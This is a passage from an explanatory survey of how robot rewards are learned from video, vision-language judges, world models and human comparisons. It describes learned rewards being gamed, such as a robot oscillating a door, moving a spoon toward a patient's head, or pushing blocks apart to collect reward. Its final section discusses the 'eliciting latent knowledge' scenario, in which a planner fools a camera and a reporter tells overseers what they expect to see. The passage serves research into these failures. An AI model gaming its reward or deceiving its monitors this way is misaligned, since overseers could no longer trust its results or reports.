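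The team's own model, REMORA, keeps a memory of earlier frames and outputs a probability for each level of progress instead of a single number. When two levels are both plausible, as with the hand at the drawer, it picks the one closer to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, this gave an average error of 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking the middle of the distribution instead raised the error to 0.060. SARM, an earlier model that the team trained on the same targets, had an error of 0.035 and put the frames in a slightly better order than REMORA did. REMORA's advantage was larger on parcels (0.011 against SARM's 0.018), but only one of the 196 parcel test recordings contained a mistake. Wang and colleagues measured the estimates' accuracy but have not yet used them to train a robot.

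These labels reintroduce human judgement. Someone decided which frames count as mistakes, and the formula makes the size of a setback depend on how long it lasts. A bottle that rolls under the table for three seconds reduces progress as much as one that cracks and takes three seconds to pick up. Every recording ends in success, so the benchmark has no example of damage that ruins the task.

### The last frame and the missing body

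XIRL and VIP also take the final image as the goal, which shows more than the result of the task. In one of Verghese and Atkeson's trials, the goal image for folding a cloth showed the gripper above two stacked corners. The robot trained on VIP's reward skipped the first corner, moved its empty gripper straight to that position and stopped. TimeRewarder needs no goal image, but its training still treats the last frame of each video as the furthest point of progress. In home video, that frame may show the person turning to something else. Verghese and Atkeson had to trim clips because the labelled start and end times were not always accurate.

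The motion reward depends less on the demonstrator's body because it tracks only objects. But it compares the robot with a person at the same fraction of the task, so it assumes that both divide their time in roughly the same way. It also assumes that the robot can move the objects as a person would. A person opens a jar by holding it in one hand and turning the lid with the other, but a one-armed robot has to find another way, which may earn less reward. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) notes more generally that robots may need their own data or practice even when human video supplies the supervision.

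### Rewarding the look of a task

Videos of people succeeding do little to teach a network to distinguish the causes of success from what merely accompanies it. In one failed attempt to open a microwave, the robot missed the handle but pulled its arm back anyway. VIP's reward still gave it some credit for this movement, while the motion reward gave it none because the door had not moved.

Liu and colleagues found something similar when a simulated robot arm made the movements of opening a window without touching it. VIP and another progress reward rated the attempt too highly, but TimeRewarder did not. So time-based rewards can sometimes distinguish doing a task from only making the movements, at least in a simulator where the network has seen 100 videos of the same robot.

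A network's high score on successful videos is poor evidence that it can tell better attempts from worse ones. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a network on tracked movement from five successful demonstrations per task. On new successful attempts, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with time. On a mix of successes, partial successes and random movement, the correlation between its ranking and the simulator's was 0.60. A short program that a language model wrote from the same demonstrations reached 0.80.

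Changes in appearance hurt these rewards further. When the researchers changed the colour and size of the objects, the program's ranking score fell from 0.80 to 0.53. ReWiND, the strongest earlier model in the comparison, fell from 0.53 to 0.45. On a real arm, the researchers reused rewards learned with one box to teach the robot to open two others, far fewer designs than are found in homes. After 30 minutes of practice with the program's reward, the robot opened one box in 18 of 20 attempts and the other in 17 of 20. With ReWiND's reward, it never opened either.

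VIPER shows how a reward can pick up incidental details. Its expert videos of the game Pong showed only matches in which the opponent had no points. The video model learned the scoreboard along with the play, and when the opponent scored, the agent tended to play erratically. Covering the scoreboard during training generally made the agent more stable. In another set of tasks, the robot arm in the demonstrations barely moved between frames, so the model rated standing still as very likely and the trained policies rarely moved. Using every fourth frame fixed this. Escontrela and colleagues add that the reward may favour whatever is easy to predict.

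In each of these cases, someone noticed the problem and knew what to change. But nobody would think to account for every habit in a collection of home videos. For example, if people always tap the spoon on the pan before serving, the taps come late in the video, and a time-based reward may count them as progress.

The motion reward also has a different kind of weakness, which is that moving an object backwards earns 0 instead of a negative number. Suppose opening a door takes 20 steps, the attempt lasts 100 steps, and the network always predicts that a half-open door will open further. A point on the door then earns 20 if the robot opens it once, but about 50 if the robot swings it back and forth until time runs out. Verghese and Atkeson don't report any behavior like this, and their training keeps the robot close to its demonstrations, so it has little chance to discover it.

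### Completion or preference?

Time-based rewards assume what the demonstrator wants rather than inferring it. The mathematics behind both VIP and TimeRewarder uses a reward of −1 for every step until the goal and 0 at the goal, and Liu and colleagues' justification treats the demonstrator as following the best policy for that reward. This assumes that the person in the video wants only to finish as soon as possible.

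Suppose a filmed cook carries soup to the table in 20 seconds, 8 of which go on a wide detour around a toddler. Walking straight past the child would take 2. The frames before and after the detour are 8 seconds apart, so getting from one to the other counts as 0.4 of the task. A robot that brushes past the toddler earns roughly the same 0.4 in a quarter of the time, provided the network doesn't give the frames in between lower scores. It also reaches the success bonus after 14 seconds instead of 20, so with a discount of 0.95 per second, the bonus is worth 49% of its full value instead of 36%. The reward therefore favors brushing past the toddler, even though the video shows the cook taking care to avoid the child.

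Some safeguards against exploitation narrow the objective further. Xu and colleagues worry about a robot that hovers near its target to collect reward and never puts the object down. To prevent this, they build on a theorem from 1999. If $R$ is the success signal, $\phi$ is a score for progress and $\gamma$ is the discount, the robot receives

$$R'=R+\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)$$

and any policy that is best for $R'$ is also best for $R$. Going back and forth then gains nothing. But the same theorem means that $\phi$ can only help the robot find the best policy for $R$ faster. If $\phi$ had somehow picked up that people walk around toddlers, a robot that optimized $R'$ perfectly would still ignore it unless $R$ mentioned toddlers too.

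Rewards for copying behaviour step by step can capture more of how the demonstrator does the task. If people always carry a full cup around the laptop, the motion network will predict a curved path, and the robot will get more reward for following it. Verghese and Atkeson say their network learns a preference, but they use the word narrowly, to mean how objects tend to move at each step of a task. The formula has no term for the cup's speed, and knocking over a glass on the way doesn't lower the reward if the software isn't tracking the glass.

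VIPER copies everything its video model can represent, so it would tend to keep the detour around the toddler, but it also kept the scoreboard. A reward that copies less picks up fewer of people's habits but also loses more of their care. The video does not show which of its parts matter, so separating the care from the habits requires a judgement from outside the video.

None of these rewards measure whether anyone wants the task done now. A network trained on clips of people clearing tables would give the maximum reward for carrying someone's unfinished drink to the sink, even if it estimated progress exactly. Whoever chose the label decides which task the robot does.

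## Can language tell the system what people want?

A task label such as "open microwave" is already language, but each new label tends to need its own clips. Engineers would rather type a sentence and get a reward for it immediately. Vision-language models might allow this, because they can relate a sentence to a scene that nobody has labelled. A sentence can also specify things that a photograph can't show, such as clearing the table but leaving any unfinished drinks.

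### Comparing an image with a sentence

The simplest method uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Its training on captioned images pulls the representation of each image towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the similarity directly as a reward:

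$$R(s)=\frac{T(l)\cdot I(s)}{\|T(l)\|\,\|I(s)\|}$$

Here $T(l)$ and $I(s)$ are the representations of the sentence $l$ and of a picture of the current state $s$. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, as in the motion reward, so it is 1 when they point the same way. An engineer chooses the sentence, but how well a picture matches it depends on how thousands of other people captioned their pictures.

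The team trained a simulated humanoid with sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One researcher watched 100 attempts at each of eight poses and counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose at least half the time. It succeeded every time on five poses, including kneeling and the splits. It managed hands on hips in 64% of attempts, and never succeeded at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. The researchers suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the humanoid's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible.

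The reward also depended on how the scene looked. With the simulator's standard colours and camera, the humanoid learned to kneel in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position to 100%. The humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, likewise found that larger models gave more accurate rewards and produced more capable agents.

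To make the reward ignore irrelevant details, Rocamonde and colleagues added a second sentence describing the starting situation, "a humanoid robot", and gave more weight to differences along the line from that sentence to the first. This made the reward agree better with human labels on the kneeling task. They kept part of the original comparison because the line may not contain everything relevant.

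Some instructions fit this formula badly whatever the weights. Captions mostly describe what is in a picture, so "a table with no cup on it" may match a picture of a cup better than a picture of a bare table. "The cup on the plate" and "the plate on the cup" may be hard to tell apart because they contain the same words. A single image can't show whether the robot wiped the table before or after putting the cup back.

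### Training a model to judge attempts

More recent systems give a vision-language model the instruction and a video of the attempt, and train it to output a score. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, used scores from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). They had plenty of robot recordings, but nearly all showed successes, so they made failures out of them:

1. They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a failure if the instruction was to clean the pot, and a partial success if it was to put the pepper on the shelf.
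2. They cut successful videos short, so the task was unfinished.

OpenAI's language model GPT-5 mini described each video and planned the new instructions, a smaller model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini rejected examples whose scores didn't fit. The team added attempts that people had scored in RoboArena, a public collection of robot trials. They then trained two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, on the resulting 45,072 examples.

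They then compared 22 models, including their own two, on 2,831 examples that a person had checked. The larger RoboReward model was off by 0.67 points on average, GPT-5 mini by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, by 0.91. GPT-5 mini's result may overstate its accuracy, because it had helped to produce the labels and the people checking them saw its reasoning. Without the invented failures, the smaller RoboReward model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

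The team also trained a real robot arm with scores from different judges and tested each result in 20 trials.

| Who scored the practice attempts | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward (larger model) | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

On the monkey task, the robot learned almost nothing with one model as the judge, but became useful with another whose measured accuracy was 0.24 points higher. The person still did better than either model.

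### Learning from failures

An earlier system, ReWiND, also learns a progress reward that depends on an instruction, but it uses reversed videos as its examples of failure. According to Xu and colleagues, ReWiND needs demonstrations of about 20 tasks in the place where the robot will work.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, wanted to use real failures as well. The difficulty is that nobody knows what progress score to give each frame of a failed attempt. It is much easier to say that the failure is worse than a success at the same task. Robometer therefore trains a version of Qwen3-VL on three things at once:

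$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{progress}}+\mathcal L_{\text{comparison}}+\mathcal L_{\text{success}}$$

The first term trains the model to estimate progress, using elapsed time in expert videos as the correct answer. The second trains it to pick the better of two videos for a given instruction, and the third trains it to recognise when the task is finished. Some pairs contrast a success with a real failure, and others contrast a video with a partly reversed copy. In a third kind of pair, one video shows a different task from the one in the instruction, and its correct progress score is zero however well the robot did that task.

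The training data contain over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. For testing, the team collected 976 new recordings at three institutions. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well each model ranked failed, partial and successful attempts at the same task. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so guessing gives about 0.

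| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress and success only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, no real failures | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Same data, ReWiND-style network | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The first column hardly changes across the top three rows, while the second doubles. The network that Xu and colleagues trained on successful demonstrations showed a similar gap between following successful videos and ranking attempts.

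On a real robot arm, training with Robometer's scores raised the success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes of practice. With scores from the smaller RoboReward model, the success rate reached 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised it from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. Robometer scores every frame and RoboReward uses a coarse scale, so part of the gap may come from the format of the scores rather than their accuracy. The team also used Robometer to train DreamZero, a policy with a built-in world model, and its success rate rose from 20% to 70%.

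### Labels without annotators

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, took nearly all of their supervision from the order of frames. They sampled successful or demonstration videos from 24 collections and trained three evaluators from the same Qwen3-VL model. One compares two frames, another estimates progress in steps of 10%, and the third classifies the task as complete or incomplete.

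The judges were not very accurate. The progress judge picked the right one of 11 levels 14% of the time, compared with 9% for uniform guessing, and came within two levels 51% of the time. The completion judge was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the original Qwen3-VL. In frame comparisons, the correlation with the true order rose only from 0.26 to 0.30. However, the same judge got the direction of change right in about 85% of steps on simulated attempts.

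Even so, in a simulator, the progress judge raised a policy's success from 55.6% to 58.9%, compared with 60.7% for the simulator's own reward. Adding the three judges' scores together gave only 55.3%. With Robometer as the judge, success reached 57.4%, and with RoboReward it fell to 53.4%. These gaps are small, and each figure comes from a single trained policy. Each of the three papers also reports that its own model did best in its own tests.

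The effects were larger on real robots. The team recorded 60 attempts per task, had the judge score them, and trained the policy to copy the better ones.

| Task | Starting policy | Original Qwen3-VL as judge | Trained progress judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Can onto cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull tissue from box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

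The original model was the best judge of the tissue task but did serious damage on the drawer task. Testing it only on tissues would not have revealed this problem.

### Which mistakes do the most harm?

Lee and colleagues examined errors made by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In one attempt, the gripper missed the drawer handle and collapsed beside it. The drawer stayed shut, but the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. When the researchers asked it to describe the video, the model described the gripper's fingers closing around the handle and pulling the box. It had filled in what usually happens in such videos. In another attempt, the drawer opened, but the model gave it a 2, and its description stopped before the grasp.

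False positives, in which the judge rewards a failed attempt, are especially harmful early in training, when real successes are rare. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successes. The table uses invented error rates to show what share of rewarded attempts really succeeded.

| | Policy succeeds 5% of the time | Policy succeeds 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves 20% of failures | 19% | 82% |
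| Judge approves 5% of failures | 49% | 95% |

With the worse judge and the weaker policy, four out of five rewards go to failures. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so those failures become more common. Lee and colleagues started with policies that succeeded 5% and 10% of the time, so those policies were in the high-risk column.

Liang and colleagues saw this happen with RoboReward, which often gave full marks when the robot had picked up the wrong object. The high score also ended the attempt early, so the robot had no chance to correct itself. Robometer's training includes mismatched videos and instructions to address this mistake. In tests on 100 attempts in unfamiliar scenes, it detected failures with an average F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. It still misses rare kinds of failure that are missing from its training data.

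### Where the camera stands

In a third error that Lee and colleagues describe, the robot was told to move the toy monkey on top of the yellow towel, but it held the monkey in the air above the towel. The model gave the attempt the maximum score. A camera looking down on a table shows much the same picture whether an object is resting on a towel or hanging over it.

Words such as "left" depend on the camera too. In the labelling rules for RoboReward, left and right follow the robot's point of view if its base is visible, and the camera's if it isn't. If the camera faces the robot, a small camera movement that takes the base out of the picture reverses the meaning of "put the cup on the left".

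A judge can also lose sight of the object at the end of an attempt, for example because the arm blocks the view. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by sampling up to ten frames per attempt and averaging the three highest scores. But this also makes high scores more likely for attempts that reach the goal and then undo it.

Training on many viewpoints helps, and Robometer did well from camera positions that were new to it, but this training can't supply information that no camera shows. The Robometer paper notes that the model has no information about contact forces or how secure a grasp is until something visibly goes wrong.

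### Tasks inside a world model

The judges described so far score video of real or simulated attempts. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) instead puts the task and the reward inside the world model. Its agent, Dreamer 4, plays Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and turn them into tools. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get a diamond.

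Dreamer 4 learned only from recordings, 2,541 hours of play by paid players, with their actions and a log of game events. Training had three stages:

1. The world model learned to predict the next frames from earlier frames and actions.
2. The researchers added an input for the current task, and trained the network to predict what the players did and when they earned a reward. There were 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe, and the reward came from the event log.
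3. The agent practised inside the world model's predictions, with the learned reward predictor scoring the results. A penalty kept it close to the players' behaviour.

The team designed the model so that the requested task would not affect its predictions. The part of the network that predicts the next frame has no access to the task, so asking for a diamond doesn't make the model predict one. The team also trained the predictions on an ordinary sample of play, because training on successes would have made them too optimistic.

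They tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long games.

| Furthest item | Copying players, starting from a language model | Copying players, starting from the world model | After practice in imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 77% | 89% | 90% |
| Iron pickaxe | 11% | 17% | 29% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

The language model was Google's Gemma 3, which had also been trained on images. Learning to predict Minecraft video prepared an agent to play Minecraft better than Gemma's far broader training did. The video-prediction agent obtained diamonds in only seven of every 1,000 games, but no previous agent had obtained them by learning from recordings alone.

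Most of the video may not need action labels. In one test, the researchers kept all 2,541 hours of video but included recorded actions for only 100 of them. On two measures of prediction quality, the model got 85% and 100% of the improvement it would have got with all the actions. With 10 hours of actions, it got 53% and 75%. This test covered only predictions. The diamond agent had actions for all its video, and each of its rewards needed an entry in the event log.

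People set the agent's objective by choosing the 20 tasks and by giving it a fixed list of 25 steps for reaching a diamond, starting with ten logs. Each task was specified by a code number rather than a sentence. Hafner and colleagues say that text could easily replace these numbers, but a reward predictor trained on 20 events would still need more training to handle a 21st. The event log also doesn't record who owns anything, so an agent asked for logs would get the same reward for cutting down a tree as for taking apart another player's cabin.

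### When a language model also sets the tasks

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, leaves more of these choices to a model. SIMA 2 is a Gemini-based agent that plays video games from the screen and follows spoken or written instructions. It first learns from human play. It can then practise on its own, with a Gemini model proposing tasks and scoring the attempts, and the results become training data for the next version. DeepMind has also tried the agent in interactive scenes that Genie 3, a world model, generates from text descriptions.

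Gemini now chooses each task and judges whether the agent completed it, so a human player no longer has to. Both decisions depend on what Gemini learned from text and later training, and on the prompts that engineers wrote for it. The agent can therefore practise in worlds for which nobody has written a reward. But a world from Genie 3 has no event log like Minecraft's, so Gemini can judge the attempt only from the video. If Genie 3 wrongly shows a door opening, Gemini will count the attempt as a success even if it interprets the video correctly.

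### What the instruction leaves out

People rarely state the obvious. Someone who asks a robot for soup doesn't add that it should walk around the toddler, and a judge that scores only whether the soup arrives won't take the toddler into account. Rocamonde and colleagues warned in 2023 that a reward will be wrong if the text describes too little of what the person intends, and that the risk grows with the complexity of the task.

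The labels for RoboReward show how a judge can learn to overlook such things. The scoring rules cover only the final state, so a robot that frightens the toddler on the way still gets a 5 if the soup arrives. They also separate major requirements from minor ones. If an object ends up in the right place but the cloth that was under it doesn't, the suggested score is 4, because the cloth counts as minor. That may be fine for a tea towel under a toy, but it would annoy someone who had put the cloth there to protect an antique table.

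A user could write "don't scratch the table" into the instruction, but these judges' training data contains few prohibitions. The instructions invented for RoboReward had to be short commands that name something to do, and Robometer's mismatched pairs swap one task for another. A judge could learn from this data to check whether the right object reached the right place, but still be bad at detecting things the robot was supposed to avoid. Liang and colleagues suggest training an extra output on safety labels, but people would have to decide what is unsafe.

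### Does language bring common sense with it?

There is a good case that language can. Robometer's ranking score fell from 0.64 to 0.01 when a ReWiND-style network replaced its pretrained vision-language model, with the same data and training objectives. The new network was also smaller, so the loss of text pretraining can't explain the whole drop, but a million robot recordings evidently were not enough on their own. The original Qwen3-VL recognised completed tasks about as well as the specially trained version. A language model can also usually explain, when asked, why one shouldn't take a drink from a person who is holding it, a reason that footage labelled "clear table" doesn't state.

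But the judges in these experiments score only whether the robot did what the instruction named, and their benchmarks test the same thing. A judge may have learned that people dislike losing their coffee and still give 5 out of 5 for a clear table, because the scoring rules cover only the table. Further training on such scores might even teach it to ignore the rest of what it has learned. The judge would then misgeneralize as the mug-clearing robot did.

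When the mistake is in the judge, people can look for it and correct it in ways that weren't possible with the raw distance to a photograph. They can test the judge on recorded videos before any robot uses it. In simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy and how well the robot learned. People can also read the judge's explanations, although the one about the drawer handle was false, and correct its scoring rules in plain words.

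On the evidence so far, language is a good way to tell a robot which task to do, but a weak way to specify everything else that matters while doing it. Engineers could ask the judge whether anyone present would object, and have it score the whole video instead of just the end. But its answer would still be a guess about those particular people, based on what people in general have written. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest using a model that can discuss the task with the user first. In the case of the half-full mug, the model would only have to ask whether anyone was still drinking from it.

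## Can people correct the objective by judging imagined futures?

If a robot asks whether anyone is still drinking, the answer settles only what to do with one mug. A world model lets people correct the objective itself. Engineers can use it to show people what the robot would do in situations that have not come up yet, then train the objective on those people's reactions before anything breaks. People have to be able to watch the predictions, so a JEPA would need an extra network to turn its predicted representations into images.

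### Learning from comparisons

People usually find it easier to choose between two clips than to score one. To learn a reward from such choices, engineers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers clip $B$ to clip $A$ as

$$P(B\succ A)=\frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

where $r$ adds up the rewards that a network gives to the steps of a clip. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as likely as possible.

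Suppose clip A shows the robot carrying a half-full mug to the sink and clip B shows it leaving the mug alone. The network gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1, so it predicts a chance of $e^1/(e^2+e^1)$, or 27%, that someone prefers B. The person chooses B. The training loss is $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.3, and training reduces it by raising B's total and lowering A's. If the totals move to 0.5 for A and 2.5 for B, the predicted chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

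This is the maximum-entropy model of choice with two options and the person's rationality set to 1, so it still assumes that people's mistakes are random. But both options are on the screen, unlike in ordinary video.

### ReQueST

Most randomly chosen clips would teach the network little. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, a method that searches for the clips most worth asking about:

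1. A policy moves at random, and a generative model learns from the recordings how situations start and how they respond to actions.
2. Software searches this model for informative imagined clips.
3. A person labels each step of the clips as good, unsafe or neutral. (Comparisons would also work.)
4. Several reward networks train on all the labels collected so far.
5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 until the person is happy with what the clips show. A planner then uses the networks' average as its objective.

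The search in step 2 looks for the clip $\tau$ that maximizes

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is how likely the generative model finds the clip, $\lambda$ sets how much realism matters, and $J$ measures how useful a label would be. ReQueST uses four versions of $J$ in turn.

| Clips the search looks for | Why a label helps |
|---|---|
| The reward networks disagree | The answer is likely to change the reward |
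| Predicted reward is high | The person can mark down behaviour that the reward overrates |
| Predicted reward is low | The networks get examples of danger that nobody had to cause |
| The clip is unlike earlier ones | The labels cover more kinds of situation |

Searching for disagreement could catch the mug-clearing robot's mistake. Suppose every mug so far has been empty, and one network has learned to reward clearing mugs while another has learned to reward clearing empty mugs. They agree on every labelled clip but would score a clip of a half-full mug being cleared differently, so the search would pick it out. This works only if the generative model can generate clips of half-full mugs and the networks haven't all learned the same wrong rule.

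In one test, an agent had to cross a square to a goal without entering a trap. It started in a corner far from the trap during training, but right beside it during the test. The reward learned with ReQueST correctly identified every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents that had learned only from real movement during training failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed this test so that real movement would rarely reach the trap, and a program with access to the true reward supplied all the labels. ReQueST also did better than the same alternatives in a car-racing game. Unrealistic clips were essential in the square, but realistic clips worked best in the racing game, where a person would find odd images hard to judge.

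Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, then tried the method with real people. The agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena to provide recordings for the world model, while labelling took only 10 hours. A contractor watched imagined clips and drew a curve under each to rate how good each moment was, from −1 to 1.

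The agent collected two apples on average, compared with one for random movement. A standard reinforcement learning agent collected all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of which happened when contractors made mistakes while recording.

The curves were also flawed because contractors drew them according to the distance to the nearest apple. The best plan would have been to walk up to an apple and stand there without eating it. The team fixed this in code by adding a bonus whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when the agent eats the apple.

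### Newer models and real users

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) replaced the search with a person who plays the racing game inside the world model and occasionally crashes on purpose. About five minutes of play produced enough clips. The paper's version of ReQueST took over three minutes to generate each clip, or about four hours for the 75 clips used for its best result.

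The person then compares 500 pairs of clips, which takes about an hour, and says whether either clip is unsafe. If exactly one is unsafe, training aims for a 100% predicted chance that people prefer the safe one. If both are safe, it aims for only a 75% chance that people prefer the clip the person chose. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the scores reach the 75% target when they differ by $\ln 3$, about 1.1, while training toward 100% keeps pushing them further apart. Safety therefore counts for more than speed. The resulting car left the road significantly less often than one trained on plain comparisons, but it also covered less track. The method still worked despite many wrong answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, but it failed once more than about 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

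*Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a video generator with 1.5 billion parameters, further trained on the Droid recordings, as its world model. An existing robot policy acted inside it, with reworded instructions and varied starting positions to make its attempts more diverse. People watched 400 imagined attempts per task and kept the 25 to 50 that succeeded. After the policy trained on those, its success rate on unfamiliar objects and instructions rose from 38.7% to 83.4%. People filtered the attempts directly, without a reward network, whereas *VLAW* (2026) uses a learned reward model for the filtering.

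These people judged whether the robot in a video had done what the instruction said, but the video itself might be wrong. Guo and colleagues report that their model handles collisions and sliding objects imprecisely. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) describes imagined videos that don't match the commanded actions, so a person could approve a result that those actions wouldn't produce.

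The question people are asked also matters. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of two imagined routes through a maze. One takes seven steps, and the other takes three because the model lets the agent pass through a wall. If people are asked which route is better, they may choose the short one, and the reward then reinforces the model's mistake. They would choose the long one if asked which is more realistic. The paper uses answers about realism to repair the world model instead of training a reward. With 1,600 comparisons aimed at the model's most uncertain predictions, accuracy in a 10-by-10 maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. However, a program gave those answers, and learning a model from scratch this way took about a million comparisons to match 1,000 real observations. *WorldReward* (2026) scores imagined videos on how well they follow commands and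 how good they look, so it also doesn't measure whether anyone wants the outcome.

### Rewards that learn the wrong feature

A reward can predict people's choices almost perfectly and still be useless as an objective. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons per task, using a program instead of a person to make the choices. They then trained one simulated robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

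| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly every clip showed the spoon approaching from in front of the patient's face. Moving the spoon backwards, towards the head, therefore correlated with success, and the network rewarded that movement instead of closeness to the mouth. The robot got the highest reward by carrying the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, speed happened to correlate with success, so the robot folded its arm and spun. The learned rewards scored these behaviours above those of robots trained on the true reward, so poor training of the robots wasn't the cause.

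Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification. Unlike in CoinRun, the reward itself is wrong, and testing it on more clips of the same kind doesn't reveal the problem. When the simulated person sometimes chose at random, the robots did far worse, but the reward's accuracy on new comparisons didn't fall. A common remedy, penalizing the robot for straying from the training data, made the problem worse in their test.

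Kazantzidis and colleagues found a likely case of this when people gave the answers. Their car still drove well when they changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but badly when they changed both. They suspect the reward had learned to favour grey and avoid green.

ReQueST's search for high predicted reward is a sensible defence, because it would soon turn up a clip with the spoon behind the patient's head, which anyone watching would reject. But the correction works only if the person can see what is wrong and the reward network also receives that information. In another of Tien and colleagues' feeding tests, a robot whose reward network had no information about the food brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the network had that information.

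### The diamond and the camera

People judge a clip by what it shows, but they care about what is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difference with an imaginary building that protects a diamond. The building has a camera and so much machinery that nobody can follow all its possible movements. A world model predicts what the camera will show after each sequence of actions. People rate these predicted videos, a network learns to predict their ratings, and a planner searches for the actions the network rates highest.

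Some plans keep thieves out, but others replace the diamond with a perfect fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. People give the predicted video full marks because the diamond appears to be safe. Unlike the prediction of a route through the wall, this one is correct, because the camera will show what looks like a diamond. A better world model would therefore not help, and might make such plans easier to find.

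Agents already tamper with their rewards in simple simulations. In a second version of Rahtz and colleagues' apple task, the distance between two blocks determined the agent's reward. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples. The ReQueST agent did the intended task, because a contractor could see contact with the blocks and mark it as bad. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper in ways people can't recognize.

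More sensors help with ordinary gaps, as the thermal camera did for the pan of wax. Guo and colleagues found that a video model predicting only one outside view could show an object snapping into the gripper without contact, and that predicting the wrist camera's view as well greatly reduced such errors. But a planner that can find a way to fool one camera may find a way to fool four. Christiano and colleagues also think it would be dangerous to rely on extra sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

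### Reading the model's internal state

To predict that the camera will show a fake, the model must represent the swap in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the model's internal state. They would train it on simple situations, where people can supply the right answers, and hope it stays accurate in harder ones.

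But two different reporters would fit those answers equally well. One is a direct translator, which reports what the model's internal state implies about the diamond, and the other is a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the video.

| Situation | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Safe | Safe |
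| A thief carries it off in full view | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | Gone | Safe |

People can label the top two rows reliably, and both reporters get them right. If people mislabel some examples, training even favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues test proposals by looking for a conceivable case in which each would fail. In one proposal, a person secretly tampers with the building and supplies the true answers, while others see only the video. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter could still imitate a very careful viewer, who checks for every trick a human could think of and misses one based on physics no human knows.

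AI assistants could teach people more physics, but explaining what a model has learned may take far more computation than training it did, so human understanding could still lag behind what the model has learned. People might instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. That model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case they couldn't use it to tell whether the diamond is safe.

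These counterexamples show that a proposal could fail, but they don't show that failure is likely. Christiano and colleagues plan for the worst case because methods that work on today's systems may stop working on much more capable ones. Nobody has shown that a reporter trained on a real video model would become a human simulator.

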